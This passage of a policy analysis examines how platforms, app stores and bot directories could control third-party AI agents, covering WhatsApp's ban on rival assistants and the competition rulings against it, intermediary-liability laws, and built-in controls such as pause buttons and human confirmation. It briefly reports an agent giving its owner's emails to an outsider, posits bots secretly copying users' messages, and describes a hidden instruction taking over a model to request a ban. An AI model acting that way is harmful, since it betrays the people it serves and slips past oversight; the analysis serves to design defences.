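3. The app may not share data or privacy permissions with any individual piece of software unless the user explicitly agrees each time.
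4. The app must provide an index of all the software it offers, with links.
5. The app must let users identify software that exceeds its age rating, and must restrict minors' access based on their verified or declared age.

Taken literally, the guideline would make Telegram answerable to Apple for more than 10 million bots, but Apple doesn't seem to apply it that way. Apple requires an index, but Telegram had no central list of its bots in 2024. Apple also requires explicit consent each time, but a group's managers can add a bot without asking the other members. Apple may think ordinary bots aren't "offered in" a chat app, or it may not enforce these rules against them. The guideline doesn't define a chatbot, so it is hard to tell which.

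Guideline 5.1.2 would matter more for AI agents. It requires apps to disclose when they share personal data with "third-party AI" and to get explicit permission first. If this applies to bots through Guideline 4.7, Telegram must make sure the student tells her classmates which company's model receives their questions. Telegram could require her to declare the model and could show her answer to users, but it couldn't verify that answer.

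Apple would also find it hard to act against only a few bots. It can reject an update to Telegram or remove Telegram from the store, and either would affect a huge number of people. A threat to do so is therefore more believable over a whole category, such as bots that make sexual images of real people, than over one badly behaved homework bot. Apple could tell Telegram to remove the category and leave Telegram to find the individual bots. Pressure from Apple wouldn't affect agents on a computer or a website, or OpenClaw when its owner uses it in a browser.

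### When several controls fail together

Since each control point has gaps, it seems natural to use several. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same agents. Suppose a platform and a model provider each miss 20% of harmful agents. The share that gets past both is

share the platform misses × share of those that the provider also misses

If the platform and the provider each miss 20% of agents and their failures are unrelated, both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If the provider misses exactly the agents that the platform missed, both miss 0.20 × 1 = 20%, and the second check adds nothing.

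The scanners on ClawHub are a real example of overlapping failures. In the hand-checked sample described earlier, they caught an estimated 61%, 25% and 22% of the add-ons that deserved a flag. With unrelated failures, the three together would have caught

1 − 0.39 × 0.75 × 0.78 ≈ 77%

Instead, they caught about 65%. The sample was small, but it suggests that an add-on that gets past one scanner is more likely than average to get past the others.

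Checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same information. A directory's volunteer, a platform's reviewer and Apple's reviewer all test a bot from the outside, so a bot that behaves well during tests will probably get past all three. A model provider sees the bot's instructions, so adding its check to the platform's should catch more than adding another directory's.

A developer's choices can still defeat both. In the invented example with 1,000 agents, the platform's checks don't cover 960. If 90% of those use commercial models, model providers could see 864, leaving 96 that neither the providers nor the platform can see. If half of the 960 run local models instead, that number rises to 480. The second case is more likely among people who want to avoid oversight, since they may avoid commercial models, rented servers and card payments as well as official bot accounts. A careless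 hobbyist has no such motive and will probably choose whatever is easiest to set up. Several layers of control should therefore work better against accidents than against deliberate abuse.

Every layer can also block harmless agents. If three controls each wrongly block 2% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, 5.9% of harmless agents (1 − 0.98³) lose something they need. The figure would be lower if the controls wrongly blocked some of the same agents, but controls that miss different harmful agents may also block different harmless ones. In *I got banned in AntiGravity*, a post on Google's developer forum, Mauricio_Thales wrote that, as far as they knew, they had never connected an outside tool to their Google account. They asked what had triggered the restriction, and the reply quoted the terms of service.

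## Platforms' commercial interests and competition law

A platform may also block harmless agents because they compete with its products. Meta runs an AI assistant inside WhatsApp, and Slack sells AI features for searching and summarising conversations. Each company also decides which outside agents may use its chat platform. Their rules for agents can serve safety, profit or both, and outsiders often can't tell which. Competition authorities in Europe and Brazil have closely examined one such rule, WhatsApp's ban on rival AI assistants.

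### WhatsApp's ban

Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in October 2024. Other companies offered assistants there through the API that shops and airlines use to message customers. These assistants included ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Zapia, which set reminders, manage diaries and transcribe conversations.

On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the API's terms to bar AI providers from offering their technology through the API if it was the "primary" function of the service rather than an incidental one (quoted in Gomes, 2026, *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*, a Brazilian competition ruling). An airline could still use a language model to answer questions about luggage, but a company whose product was the assistant itself could not offer it through the API. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to existing assistants.

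Meta reserved the right to decide "in its sole discretion" what counted as primary. If the student moved her homework bot to WhatsApp, she could not know in advance how Meta would classify it, because the bot would do one narrow job but an AI model would do nearly all of that job.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into Meta in December 2025. The complaints came from the French start-up Agentik, a Spanish rival and the developer of the assistant Poke, according to GDN Online. In February, the Commission warned Meta that it might issue an emergency order. On 4 March, Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban.

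On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, according to the Commission's competition chief, Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*.

A small fee per message can work like a ban. Gomes cites reports that Meta planned to charge about five euro cents per message in Italy. At that price, a developer would pay about €15 a month for a user who received ten replies a day. If the homework bot sent 1,000 answers a month, the student would owe Meta €50, and about 45 US cents for the model itself if she used Claude Haiku 5.5.

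### Compliance, appeal and the Brazilian case

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July, but only in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, a law firm representing Meta. The court has apparently neither ruled on the appeal nor suspended the order.

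The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected three of Meta's arguments: that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

Italy's competition authority had issued its own emergency order earlier, in December 2025. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban, then announced that it would charge assistants there. PPC Land's *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp* reported that the Commission extended its case to Italy in April.

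In Brazil, Luzia and Zapia complained to the competition authority, CADE. On 12 January, three days before existing assistants had to leave, its investigators ordered Meta to suspend the ban and set a fine of 250,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. A federal court blocked the order, then reversed its decision on 3 March. The next day CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order, according to CADE (2026).

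Meta then tried charging in Brazil too, by treating the assistants' replies as marketing messages. It argued that the order banned only exclusion and that its price was reasonable. According to CADE, the tribunal decided in April that the charges violated the order, and it kept the daily fine in place until Meta fully complied.

All these orders are provisional. Neither the Commission nor CADE appears to have reached a final decision on whether the ban was illegal.

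### Meta's reasons

Meta said it had built the API for businesses to talk to customers, and that chatbots were overloading its systems and support staff. It also had a financial reason to object to the chatbots. Meta charges businesses for marketing messages, order updates and login codes, but lets them reply free for 24 hours after a customer writes. It expects businesses that get free replies to buy other messages too, but an AI assistant can answer questions without ever sending a message that Meta charges for.

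Meta also denied that the API was a key distribution channel for chatbots, arguing that chatbots have their own apps, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures*. After the June order, it accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". It complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

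Gomes, who reported on the case for CADE's tribunal, was not persuaded by Meta's argument about overload. Meta had listed three outages but given no technical evidence that chatbots caused them. It had also let existing assistants stay for three months after announcing the ban, which would make little sense if they were putting the service at risk. Gomes had seen no reports of damage in Italy, where the assistants had been allowed to stay throughout. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also publicly encouraged developers to bring their AI services to Meta's apps.

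Gomes pointed to mobile plans that don't count WhatsApp traffic towards a customer's data allowance. Customers on these plans use up data when they talk to an assistant in its own app, but not when they talk to it in WhatsApp. Gomes drew no conclusion about how many people prefer to use assistants in WhatsApp, because CADE hadn't yet collected the figures.

These are good arguments against the ban, but they only partly settle whether Meta may charge a fee. Carrying messages costs Meta money, and the regulators haven't publicly said what price they would have accepted. Both authorities required free access because access had been free before. A lower fee tied to Meta's costs might be allowed in a final decision.

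### The legal test in the EU

EU law lets most companies favour their own products. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which the Commission used against Meta, applies only to companies that abuse a dominant position. To issue an emergency order, the Commission had to show that Meta had probably broken this rule and that waiting for the full investigation risked serious and irreparable harm to competition.

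The Commission found that Meta had probably been dominant in consumer communication apps since at least January 2023. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission based this finding on WhatsApp's huge number of users and on network effects. People use the app their friends use, so they can't easily switch, and a new app struggles to attract users.

The probable abuse was a refusal of access. Even a dominant company can usually keep rivals out of something it has built. Steptoe explains that refusing to grant access in the first place is generally illegal only if rivals can't manage without it. But Meta had opened the API to others and then shut them out, which makes it easier for the Commission to establish an abuse. Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend partly on whether assistants need WhatsApp, so the argument about their own apps may help Meta.

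The matter was urgent because the market is new and many people are choosing an AI assistant for the first time. If small companies lost their main route to users for several years, a ruling in their favour might come too late to save them.

The order could still fail in court. The Commission has issued only one other emergency order under its current competition rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In 2001 it issued one against the data company IMS Health under earlier rules, but judges suspended it within months and the Commission eventually withdrew it. Steptoe adds that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms, did not help because none of its duties fitted the case.

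Article 102 applies only to dominant companies, so it probably restricts Meta far more than its competitors. If Meta dominates consumer communication apps in Europe, Telegram and Discord presumably don't, unless a regulator defines a narrower market that they do dominate. They could probably ban every AI agent without breaking Article 102. Brazilian law sets a lower threshold, presuming dominance at a market share of 20%.

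### Safety rules after the WhatsApp case

Meta gave capacity and cost as its reasons for the ban, so neither authority had to judge a safety rule. Any conclusion about safety drawn from this case is therefore an inference from the regulators' reasoning.

Meta could probably defend safety conditions much more easily than excluding rivals, provided that it published the conditions, kept them proportionate to a real risk and applied them to Meta AI as well. CADE's investigators objected that Meta was shutting out every rival while keeping its own assistant, and said that a dominant company must pursue its aims by the means that restrict competition least. Meta would answer much of that objection by setting conditions that Meta AI also has to meet and that other assistants can meet without leaving the platform.

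The case for publishing the conditions is weaker. Gomes quotes Meta's "sole discretion" clause but doesn't base his conclusion on it. Published criteria would mainly help Meta prove that it had treated similar assistants alike.

Gomes also wrote that access to WhatsApp shouldn't be a "blank check" for AI providers to ignore other laws. He recommended that CADE's investigators check whether the chatbot companies obey those laws and which ethical standards they use.

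The table applies this reasoning to four invented rules for WhatsApp.

| Invented rule | Nearest comparison in the case | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only Meta AI may answer questions about health | The ban on rivals | High |
| Every assistant, including Meta AI, must tell users it is an AI | None, since nobody has to leave | Low |
| Every assistant must pass a yearly audit costing €50,000 | The fee | Fairly high |
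| Meta suspends an assistant that has leaked users' chats until its developer fixes the fault | Exclusion, but of one service and for a proven fault | Low, if Meta AI would face the same penalty |

Treating everyone equally isn't always enough. A €50,000 audit would hardly affect Meta, but the student would have to close her bot. A regulator that treated a fee of a few cents per message as a ban could treat an expensive audit the same way. Meta could reduce that risk by paying for the audits itself or by requiring less of small bots.

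Meta would also need better evidence than it offered about the outages. If it wanted to require every assistant to ask for confirmation before sending a message for a user, it could support the rule with records of assistants that had sent embarrassing or damaging messages without asking. A general statement that AI agents are risky probably wouldn't be enough, especially if Meta AI could already send messages without confirmation.

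Equal treatment is also hard to demonstrate. Meta can examine its own assistant's instructions and logs but can test rivals' assistants only from the outside, and users would have to take Meta's word that Meta AI had passed its tests. It would be more convincing if an independent tester checked all the assistants. Even then, Meta could write a rule that looked neutral but suited its own design, such as a requirement to store all conversations on WhatsApp's servers.

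The current orders may make Meta cautious about new rules. The Commission restored the old terms, so Meta can presumably keep older requirements such as approved message templates. But a new condition for AI assistants would depart from those terms, and a company that breaches such an order risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover. The Brazilian order also forbids new terms that could directly or indirectly have even partly similar effects. Neither authority has said it would object to a reasonable safety rule, but Meta's lawyers might well advise asking first, which could delay safety conditions on WhatsApp while the investigations continue.

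### The dispute over Slack's motives

Slack's 2025 restriction on reading old messages raises a similar suspicion, because some of the commercial apps it slowed down compete with AI products from Slack and its owner, Salesforce. In June 2025, Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that Slack's new terms also stopped companies such as Glean from keeping long-term copies of Slack messages. Glean, which sells AI search across all the software a company uses, told customers that the change made it harder to use their own data with their chosen AI platform.

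Slack says that bulk copying puts customers' conversations at risk. Its exemption for internal apps is consistent with both this security concern and a commercial motive, since customers have more control over apps they built for themselves, but those apps also take no sales from Slack. The search interface that Slack offered instead fits its security explanation less well. Companies often launch new interfaces gradually, but while only selected partners could use this one, other developers had only the slower method for new customers. Any rule against copying also favors Slack's own AI features, which can search messages where Slack already stores them.

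The security concern is real, and a company can hold it sincerely while profiting from the solution. The public evidence doesn't show how much each motive counted. A legal challenge like the WhatsApp case would probably fail before motive was considered, because it would have to show that Slack is dominant, and Slack has a very large competitor in Microsoft Teams. In 2020, Slack complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was using its Office software to push Teams on customers.

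### Who should control the agent?

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar and his co-authors argue more broadly against leaving agents to the companies that dominate the internet. They use the term "platform agents" for agents controlled by these companies or by firms trying to displace them. They expect platform agents to increase surveillance, make it harder to switch services, and strengthen companies that are already powerful.

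They would prefer "agent advocates", which answer to the user. To make these possible, they propose public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for safety and for connecting services, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

The argument rests mostly on incentives. If a class asks an assistant which app to use for its study group, Meta has a commercial reason to want Meta AI to recommend WhatsApp, while the student who wrote the homework bot has none. This doesn't show that Meta AI gives biased answers, but users would need a way to check, and they could compare answers more easily if rival assistants were available in the same app.

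One reply is that a platform that admits user-controlled agents also admits abusive and careless ones. Telegram's image-abuse bots do what their users want but harm the people in the photos. An agent can also fail its owner, as an OpenClaw agent did when it gave its owner's emails to an outsider.

This is a strong objection to unconditional access, but Lazar and his co-authors propose access subject to safety standards. The harder disagreement is over who should write the standards and who should apply them. A platform has the records and can cut off a dangerous agent within seconds, but it may also gain customers each time it rejects a competitor. One compromise is for an outside body to write the rules and hear appeals, while the platform enforces them. That body would need to keep the cost of compliance low, because users would have fewer small developers' agents to choose from if only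 large companies could afford to comply.

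## Laws that make intermediaries responsible

Several governments have also started to write rules for platforms to enforce, though few of these laws mention bots. As of December 2026, China comes closest to using distributors to enforce AI rules, because its app stores must check AI services before listing them. In Europe and the US, intermediaries mostly have to respond to complaints or check something other than the AI service, such as a customer's age.

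### When to punish the intermediary

Gatekeeper liability means punishing someone for failing to stop another person's wrongdoing. The main argument for it is that punishing the wrongdoer often doesn't work. Suppose a man earns €5,000 from a Telegram bot that makes fake sexual images, and a court could take at most €20,000 from him. A fine deters him only if

chance of being caught × €20,000 > €5,000

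so the police would have to catch more than one such operator in four. Raising the fine to €1 million would change nothing, because he couldn't pay it. Prison might deter him, but only if the police can find him and his country cooperates. Telegram is easier to find, can pay a large fine and can cut off the bot in seconds.

In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions for gatekeeper liability to work. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoer, and the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to act. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a way around the gatekeeper.

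Telegram's image-abuse bots meet most of these conditions. Telegram can identify them from their menus, though an operator who loses one bot can open another. A homework bot that secretly emails the class list to a stranger does not meet the last two, because Telegram can neither see the email nor stop it.

App stores have trouble with detection too. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* that lawmakers like app stores because they offer a single point of enforcement. But the law professor Michael Veale told Stokel-Walker that Apple's reviewers get about 13 minutes per app, and that Samsung's average six and usually don't open the app. In that time a reviewer can check that a developer has filed a document, but can't learn much about how an AI model behaves.

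The main laws differ in whom they bind and whether they affect a small free bot:

| Law | Who has the duty | Does it affect the free homework bot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and other hosting services | Yes, if someone reports its content as illegal |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mainly the developer | Unclear for a non-commercial hobby |
| UK Online Safety Act | The platform | Yes, through the platform |
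| China's labelling measures | AI services and app stores | Probably, if it is open to the public in China |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Companion services and app stores | No, unless it offers ongoing emotional interaction |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Probably not |
| Texas's SB 2420 | App stores and app developers | Only through the chat app |

### European Union

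The Digital Services Act requires every hosting service to let people report specific content as illegal. The service must decide on each report carefully and give reasons if it restricts someone's content. It isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but a precise report can give it that knowledge. Governments may not require it to monitor everything its users post.

These rules depend on the content, so they apply to a hobbyist's bot as much as a company's. They suit a bot's public posts and description better than its hidden behaviour. For example, if a student reports that a homework bot on Telegram copies messages to a stranger, Telegram has no illegal post to review.

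The Act also makes online marketplaces identify traders before letting them sell to consumers in the EU. A marketplace must collect the trader's contact details, payment details and a copy of an identity document, and make reasonable efforts to check them. The student isn't a trader if her bot is free and has no business purpose, but a developer who sells subscriptions probably is. It is less clear when a chat platform counts as a marketplace. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are generally exempt from this rule.

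Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the system's risk class. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that it kept the August date for transparency.

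The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, even free of charge. The student is therefore the provider of the homework bot, and Telegram would have the duty only for its own AI systems. Telegram's automatic "bot" label helps her but doesn't mention AI, so she would be wise to say in the bot's profile and first message that it is an AI.

It is unclear whether the law binds her. The Act defines putting a product on the market as a commercial activity, and its exemption for personal use covers people who use AI systems but does not mention those who build them. A free bot for classmates does not clearly fit either provision. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for Article 50 in May 2026, according to CMS's *EU AI Act Developments*.

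The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. For small businesses, the Act uses the lower figure. A developer with €10,000 a year in sales would risk a fine of at most €300, which is a weak deterrent if nobody is likely to check.

Two further rules took effect on 2 December. Generators on the market before August had until then to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives the same date for new bans on AI that makes non-consensual deepfakes or child abuse material. The bans apply to AI systems, so Telegram's own duty still arises mainly when someone reports a bot. But a report should now be easier to support, because an image-abuse bot's menu is evidence of an illegal service.

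### United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act requires services where people can encounter other users' content to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains how this applies to AI. If a user makes a chatbot on a platform and offers it to others, Ofcom treats the chatbot's output as user-generated content, according to Inside Global Tech's *Ofcom explains how the UK Online Safety Act will apply* (2025). The Act also covers services that let several people talk to one chatbot at the same time.

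That fits a bot in a Discord server fairly well. Under the Act, a bot can count as a user if it interacts with people's content and the platform doesn't control it. Discord must therefore deal with an illegal post from the homework bot much as it would with one from a classmate. The student probably has no separate duty, because Discord provides the service.

The student could take her bot outside the Act without changing its answers. According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, a chatbot isn't covered if it only talks to people one to one, doesn't search multiple websites or databases and can't generate pornography. A private chat page on her own website could meet all three conditions.

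Ofcom has begun to enforce the Act against AI services. In early 2026 it opened investigations into X over its Grok chatbot and into Novi over Joi.com, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. Both companies offer their own AI services, so the cases are weak evidence of how Ofcom would treat a platform that only carries a hobbyist's bot. In February the government announced plans to extend the Act's illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers. Such a broad rule would apply to the student directly, wherever her bot ran.

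### China's app-store checks

China has two sets of rules that require distributors to help enforce AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to label what they generate. When a developer applies for a listing, the app store must ask whether the app generates content with AI. If it does, the store must check the developer's materials on labelling.

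The second set of rules has applied since 15 July 2026 to services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that app stores must verify these services' safety assessments and filings. If a service breaks the rules, the store must act, which can mean refusing the app, issuing a warning, or suspending or removing the app.

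Education services are exempt unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction, so the homework bot is outside the second set. It could fall under it if the student gave the bot a personality that comforted her classmates and remembered their worries. Being small wouldn't exempt her. A provider must assess a companion service before launch and send the report to the provincial regulator, and must do both again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

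Fines for providers run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $30,000. The penalty article names only service providers, according to the full translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), so regulators would have to rely on other laws or informal pressure to punish a careless app store. Neither set of rules mentions bots on chat platforms, so it's unclear whether a bot directory would count as a distributor.

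### Enforcement in China

There is good evidence that Chinese authorities and app stores act on AI rules. In July 2023, before these two sets of rules existed, one leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked licences (解 and 赵, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 2023). In November 2025, regulators had a batch of apps removed from stores or shut down over labelling failures (MLex, *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules*, 2025). In April 2026, they penalised CapCut, Catbox and Dreamina under several laws, including the labelling rules (China Daily).

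A national campaign then removed more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents by early July. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026) adds that Huawei's app store introduced special checks on AI services' registration and labelling. By September, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had also tightened their vetting, and the stores were rechecking apps already listed, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

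Foreign companies are affected too. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple now has a page where developers submit AI declarations for apps distributed in mainland China. New apps covered by the rules must include a declaration at submission, and existing ones have until 31 January 2027. Developers who use another company's technology may also need to supply an authorisation or a usage agreement. That could be an obstacle for a hobbyist who has no formal contract with a model provider.

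The removal figures don't separate products that an app store caught from those that officials found, and nobody appears to have measured how many of the removed products were harmless. Reviewers mostly check paperwork, which fits the few minutes they have.

### United States

American law gives intermediaries much more protection. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If the homework bot posts a false accusation against a teacher, Discord is probably protected, because the words came from the student's back end.

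Section 230 is much less certain to protect the student or the model provider. It doesn't shield anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content, and a language model composes new sentences. The defence that the model only responds to what a user typed is weak when the user asked an innocent question.

Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so Discord and Top.gg can remove a bot they have doubts about at little legal risk. But it doesn't block every legal duty to remove content. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps the person in the image, but the bot that made it may keep running. In July, San Francisco officials targeted the tools themselves by ordering Apple and Google to remove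 "nudify" apps, according to OECD's *San Francisco Orders Apple and Google to Remove AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026).

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They have extra duties towards users they know are minors, such as reminding them to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

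SB 243 has no exemption for small developers. It probably doesn't cover the homework bot, but it would cover a hobbyist's AI girlfriend on Telegram. Under the law, the operator is whoever makes the companion service available to users in California. That clearly includes the hobbyist, but a court would have to decide whether it also includes Telegram.

Texas's SB 2420 puts the main burden on app stores, which must verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and show age ratings that developers have chosen. Fox Rothschild's *Texas federal court enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, comparing it to a rule that every bookstore must check customers' ages at the door. An appeals court let the law take effect on 4 June 2026 while the case continues.

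The Fifth Circuit's order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) treats app listings as offers of a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. American courts allow more regulation of commercial offers than of other speech. The judges also noted that app stores may rely in good faith on developers' ratings, which makes the stores' burden much lighter.

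SB 2420 covers apps that people download, so it probably doesn't cover a bot that runs on a developer's server. A parent who lets a child download Discord won't be asked about each bot there. But if the court's reasoning stands, a state could use it to defend a law on bot directories, since a listing for a free bot that collects data is also arguably a commercial offer. The order was preliminary, and other courts may disagree.

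### Why liability leads to excessive removal

A platform that leaves a harmful bot running may have to pay a penalty. If it removes a harmless one, the developer and users bear most of the loss. Suppose a bot has a chance *q* of being harmful, the platform earns *b* a year from it, and the penalty for carrying a harmful bot is *L*. The platform saves money by removing the bot if

*qL* > *b*, or *q* > *b*/*L*

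For society, removal is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the value it destroys. If a harmful bot does damage *H* and a harmless one is worth *V* to its users, that means

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*V*, or *q* > *V*/(*V* + *H*)

A platform might earn €1 a year from a small bot that is worth €200 to its users if harmless and does €1,000 of damage if harmful. If the platform also faces a €1,000 penalty for each harmful bot, it will remove any bot with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, although removal does more good than harm only above about 17%. A platform with 1,000 such bots, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, will remove them all. That prevents €10,000 of damage but destroys €198,000 of value.

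The penalty in this example equals the damage, so a lower fine isn't an obvious solution. The platform removes too many bots because it receives only a small share of each bot's value. Small developers are the most exposed, since a popular bot earns the platform enough to justify a proper check.

Something like this may have happened in China in July 2026. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed their features for user-made agents on the day the rules on human-like AI took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. These "agents" were mostly chatbots with a personality, which people used for role-play, language learning and writing, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). The rules would presumably have exempted at least some of the language tutors.

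Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told 冯 (2026, *拟人化互动服务之变*) that the platforms had too many agents to check one by one and so closed access to be safe. Xue Jun of Peking University blamed the closures on compliance costs and the vague definition of emotional interaction in an interview with 宋 and 温 (2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*).

There are other possible explanations for the closure. Doubao called it a product adjustment, and had just begun charging for features aimed at office work. *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能* (吕, 2026) reports that ByteDance also kept a separate companion app, Maoxiang, where people could still create characters. Some of the value therefore moved there, although users complained of losing chatbots they had talked to for a long time. These companies also ran the AI themselves, so they faced liability as providers as well as gatekeepers. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪,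 2026) criticises the rules for not making clear who is regulated, and proposes different duties for direct and indirect providers.

Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, expects platforms to start reviewing user-made agents before publication rather than continue such closures, according to 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026). Reviews would preserve more harmless agents, provided that reviewing them costs a platform less than it earns from them.

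### A directory run by volunteers

If three students run an ad-free directory of 2,000 bots, they earn nothing from a listing, so *b* is zero. Any penalty for carrying a harmful bot then gives them a reason to remove every bot they have the slightest doubt about, though they would more likely close the site. Some volunteers closed small British forums as the Online Safety Act's duties approached in 2025 because they feared liability.

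Punishing the students would also achieve little, since they can't see the bots' back ends and developers can list their bots elsewhere. At 13 minutes per bot, one round of reviews would take 433 hours. If each student worked five hours a week, they would need 29 weeks to finish, and many of the bots would have changed by then.

Section 230 would protect such a site in the US. In the EU, the Digital Services Act would exempt it from the rules on traders because of its size, but it would still have to handle reports unless it was too uncommercial to count as a service under the Act. The UK's Online Safety Act has no general exemption for small sites, although its duties are meant to be proportionate.

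A duty to respond to specific reports is much more realistic. Ten reports a week at 20 minutes each would take the students 3 hours and 20 minutes. But deleting a listing is quicker than investigating it, so a developer could get a rival's bot removed with a false report. A law could make volunteers less tempted to delete bots without checking by protecting those who investigate a report honestly and decide to keep the bot, even if they turn out to be wrong.

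## Which safety requirements platforms and directories could enforce

A platform can build some safety requirements into its own software, so the bot can't bypass them. It can check others from outside by testing the bot or contacting its owner. For the rest, it has to rely on what the developer says. The following comparison covers nine candidate requirements and includes rough guesses at how much each would burden a hobbyist with one bot.

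| Requirement | How a platform could enforce it | Cost to a hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Visible AI label | Builds in the label, but takes the developer's word on whether the bot uses AI | One tick box |
| Reachable responsible person | Checks, by sending a message that needs a reply | A few minutes a year |
| Declaration of model and tools | Takes the developer's word | 15 minutes, plus updates |
| Reading only messages addressed to the bot by default | Builds it in | Nothing for most bots, but moderation bots need an exception |
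| Stop control for whoever installed the bot | Builds it in for the platform, but not for email or other services | Nothing |
| Human confirmation before consequential actions | Builds it in for actions on the platform, and takes the developer's word elsewhere | Slower moderation |
| Lower speed limits for new bots | Builds it in | A slower start |
| Incident reporting | Takes the developer's word, with complaints and logs as a partial check | About an hour per incident |
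| Adversarial testing before wide reach | Checks a sample of the bot's behaviour | Model fees, and time to fix faults |

Directories can test a bot, question its developer and refuse to list it, but they can't build in any of these controls because messages don't pass through them.

### Controls in the platform's own software

The strongest controls are those a platform can enforce without trusting the bot's back end. For example, a bot can't read text that Discord never sends it, even if the developer lies or a hidden instruction takes over the model. The restriction also still holds after the developer switches to another model, when an old declaration or test result may no longer apply.

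Discord already gives bots the option of reading only the messages addressed to them. Discord says that many developers turn on wider access out of habit or because they are following a tutorial. The developer of a small bot currently chooses the level of access for every server at once. Discord could also ask each server's managers, who know whether they want a bot that reads everything.

Discord server managers can already remove a bot or cut its permissions, but a pause button would be quicker and easier to undo. When a moderator pressed it, Discord would stop passing that server's messages to the bot and refuse the bot's requests there. The bot's back end would keep running, as it does after a token is revoked. Discord could notify the back end of the pause, but the developer would have to write code to act on the notification.

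Platforms could enforce human confirmation in much the same way. When an agent asked to ban someone, Discord would hold the request until a moderator clicked a button to approve it. An attacker who tricked the model into requesting the ban would still need that approval. Discord's *Developer Policy* (2024) already forbids bots to start processes on behalf of a user or server without permission, but it leaves the developer to ask for it.

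Moderators who see 200 confirmation buttons a day will stop reading them, so Discord should require confirmation only for actions that are hard to reverse. Guidelines that three Chinese authorities issued in May 2026 distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. A server's owner could sort a bot's permissions the same way. The bot might be allowed to hide a suspicious message by itself, need a moderator's confirmation to ban someone, and be barred from deleting channels.

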